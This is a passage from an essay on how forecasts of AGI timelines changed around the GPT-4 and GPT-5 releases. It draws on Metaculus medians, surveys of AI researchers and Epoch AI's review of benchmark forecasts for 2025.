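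The example assumes that the two observers agree about what each release would mean, but real people often don't. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 mentions Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and whose median date for AGI was once around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two such people could be equally surprised by the same scores and still change their forecasts by very different amounts. Marcus, who thought that AGI would need more than larger language models, could be impressed by GPT-4 and hardly change his forecast at all.

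### Is hype a baseline at all?

The believer's exact probabilities in the table are illustrative, since hype doesn't come with any. The example shows how such a person should have reacted, but it doesn't measure how many of them there were. It also shows that even someone who thought GPT-4 would most likely be modest, but gave a nearly human-level model a 20% chance, should have come away thinking AGI was less likely to arrive soon.

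It is hard to find a baseline for AI with a good track record, though some would reply that only such a baseline should count. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well, by his count predicting six milestones too early and six too late. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gave forecasts from the same survey a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

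The researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but by Alexander's grading it had reached that level in 2019.

Forecasting specialists have a better general record, but not much of one on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of how far the Metaculus community's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies. The margin was 1.25 for all 1,373 yes-or-no questions and 0.88 for the 56 about AI. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity and found limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead.

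A track record helps an onlooker decide whose forecast to adopt. Elga calls an advisor whose judgment one defers to completely a "guru", and anyone who treats Metaculus as a guru should be surprised by outcomes that Metaculus gave a low probability. But a person who trusted a poor forecast also had expectations, and usually has more to learn from the outcome.

Size, date and ability should also be judged separately. The rumor was about size, and a smaller model than rumored can be a sign of faster progress. Suppose someone believed that GPT-4's test scores would require 100 trillion parameters, then learned that about 1.8 trillion had been enough. That person should think human-level AI is closer, because the same ability needs less hardware. Only someone who inferred from the rumor that GPT-4 would be far more capable than it was has reason to think human-level AI is further away. Reaching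 the same ability later than expected, however, means slower progress, as hold_my_fish argued.

Even observers who look only at ability can reach different conclusions if they use different measures. The same commenter conceded that anyone who cared most about the bar exam could justifiably see progress as speeding up.

The most damaging objection is that anyone can pick a baseline afterward to suit a conclusion. For example, after new models in 2019 and 2020, the commenter hold_my_fish had expected GPT-4 in 2021. It fell short by that standard, but it was close to what the commenter had expected in the days before the release. Although hold_my_fish reported both expectations, a less scrupulous writer could have quoted only the first to argue that AI was slowing down.

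One remedy is for observers to write down beforehand what they expect and what they would conclude if they were wrong. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written after a skim of Carlsmith's essay, lists predictions for the next year or so and how its author should change their mind if those were wrong. Nobody seems to have done this for the hype about GPT-4, so claims that GPT-4 disappointed the public depend on expectations that people reconstructed later.

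### Forecasts of human-level AI after GPT-4

Expectations differed widely before the release. In the tournament that closed on 31 October 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. In January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that could pass as human in a test against determined judges. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a thirtyfold gap.

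Because the baselines were so far apart, GPT-4 could have moved people in both directions. But nearly all the recorded changes were towards earlier dates, and much of the movement happened before GPT-4 came out.

Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI. The "weak" one requires a single system that can do a set of tasks that are easy for a typical college graduate. The "strong" one adds robotics, expert knowledge and a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine. The table combines the medians Hadshar reported with those in two accounts written after GPT-4's release, Leong's (2023) *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

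| When the forecast stood | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 | a little over two years away | about ten years away |
| The Decoder's article, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The median for weak AGI fell by about 17 years, 14 or 15 of them before ChatGPT. Alexander traced most of the fall to April 2022 and wrote that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect. A larger share of the fall for strong AGI came after ChatGPT, eight or nine years out of about 26. The figures don't separate ChatGPT's effect on that later drop from GPT-4's.

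Most commenters on Metaculus attributed the April 2022 drop to PaLM, a Google language model that appeared to confirm larger training runs would keep producing better models. One forecaster admitted that the results had been predictable but said they "still remove uncertainty". That is a legitimate reason to update, though a fall of more than a decade suggests that many people hadn't really expected the results. New participants may also have caused some of the fall, since the number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 to 747 over its lifetime.

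A commenter on Leong's post fitted a straight line to the forecasts for strong AGI. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed, and at that rate it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 was steeper and gave 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and people were still forecasting AGI in 2026. The method also conflicts with conservation of expected evidence, because a forecaster who believed the median would keep moving earlier should have moved their own date earlier at once. Another commenter read the same points as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch.

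hold_my_fish compared forecasts on six Metaculus questions from before and after GPT-4's release. According to Robert_AIZI, four of the six had moved to earlier dates. This isolates GPT-4's effect better than comparisons over longer periods do, but one person chose the questions and estimated the values by eye from graphs.

Researchers' forecasts also changed substantially. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared 738 survey answers from June to August 2022 with 2,778 from October 2023. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. The date for a similar question about all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

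ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so the surveys can't be used to separate their effects. At most about a quarter of the people who answered in 2023 could also have answered in 2022, so the change doesn't mainly reflect individuals revising their views. Question wording also had a large effect on the answers. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37, so wording alone doesn't explain the shift.

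Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less, by one year on average. After the same eventful year, researchers' combined forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11.

Some of the evidence is only about ChatGPT. The judges in Alexander's grading decided that it had reached five milestones that the 2022 researchers expected to take four to ten years. It came out about three months after the survey closed, so it should have been a big surprise to them. People who already knew GPT-3 had less to learn from it. One person in the online discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* said it hadn't changed their estimate much because they had seen other language models, but it had made short timelines "feel a lot more real".

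Carlsmith described the same split in himself. His explicit beliefs had allowed for rapid improvement in language models, but he still felt surprised when he tried one of the latest. He regarded this as an error because his intuitions hadn't reflected information he already had. A commenter under Leong's post defended people who changed their minds only after public releases. The commenter argued that earlier news about AGI had sounded much like the promotion of cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct access could show that GPT-4 worked. Trying the product gave new evidence to people who had reasonably distrusted the reports.

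Matthew Barnett's change of mind also came in stages. According to Robert_AIZI, when Barnett conceded his bet against short timelines, he said that he had revised his views months earlier, partly because of ChatGPT. But an update to Barnett and Besiroglu's post shows that almost four weeks before ChatGPT came out, he already expected to lose.

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was surprised too. About two weeks after GPT-4's release, he said it was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this kind of system would scale. But he was already alarmed before the release. In the *Full Transcript* of his February 2023 appearance on the Bankless podcast, he says that "we are hearing the last winds start to blow". Someone nearly certain of disaster can't become much more certain, so his level of worry is a poor measure of how much GPT-4 surprised him.

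The record lacks people whose estimates fell after GPT-4's release. gwern and hold_my_fish thought three years should have produced more than GPT-4, but neither said in the thread that they now expected AGI later. The people with the highest hopes left few dated forecasts, so even if GPT-4 lowered their estimates, the data would hardly show it.

People may also change their forecasts after a release for reasons that have little to do with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, wrote that people sometimes update because they have thought through the arguments more carefully. He said this often happens around big announcements because they prompt people to revisit their forecasts. He had left his own AGI forecast on Metaculus unchanged for two years before revisiting it in April and May 2022.

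### GPT-5 and the forecasts for 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), a Metaculus question that opened the day after GPT-4's release, drew about 1,200 forecasters. Their last recorded median was 14 August 2025, a week later than the actual date, but a final forecast shows little about what people expected earlier. In the March 2023 thread, one commenter thought OpenAI would probably ship a new version every year or so, a schedule GPT-5 missed by about 17 months.

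Some people at OpenAI reportedly believed in 2023 that GPT-5 would be AGI. GPT-5 was a disappointment by that standard, however well it did on tests.

Estimates of when AGI would arrive did move later around this time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters' estimates at several dates. From 2025 to 2026, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland had done. Only one person in the comparison, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

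AI kept improving throughout 2025, but several people who had forecast very fast progress came to expect AGI later. This matches the believer in the worked example better than anything recorded in 2023. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as that scenario had predicted. Progress at 80% of an extremely fast forecast is still fast, but it gives the forecaster a reason to push the date back. GPT-5 was one of many releases that year, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the change in forecasts it caused.

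Surveying the same people repeatedly would help separate such causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a repeat survey of a panel that the institute first questioned in the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

Epoch AI's review tests expectations for 2025 more directly, because 421 people had made numerical forecasts beforehand. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the best results that any company's models had achieved by the end of the year.

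| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points lower |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points higher |
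| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points higher |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times as much |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | less than a third |

The survey's starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% and 71.7%, and the organizers updated the survey several weeks after it opened. Some people had already forecast from the lower figures. If they had seen the new scores, their median forecast for SWE-bench might have been even further above the result.

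Forecasters gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability because they might attract scrutiny. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict what models will be able to do and still miss the reported score.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act independently, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

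Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI thought the respondents were probably more confident of rapid near-term progress than almost anyone else. They still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. If it had used a number from the end of that year, threefold growth would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion, still well below the actual result.
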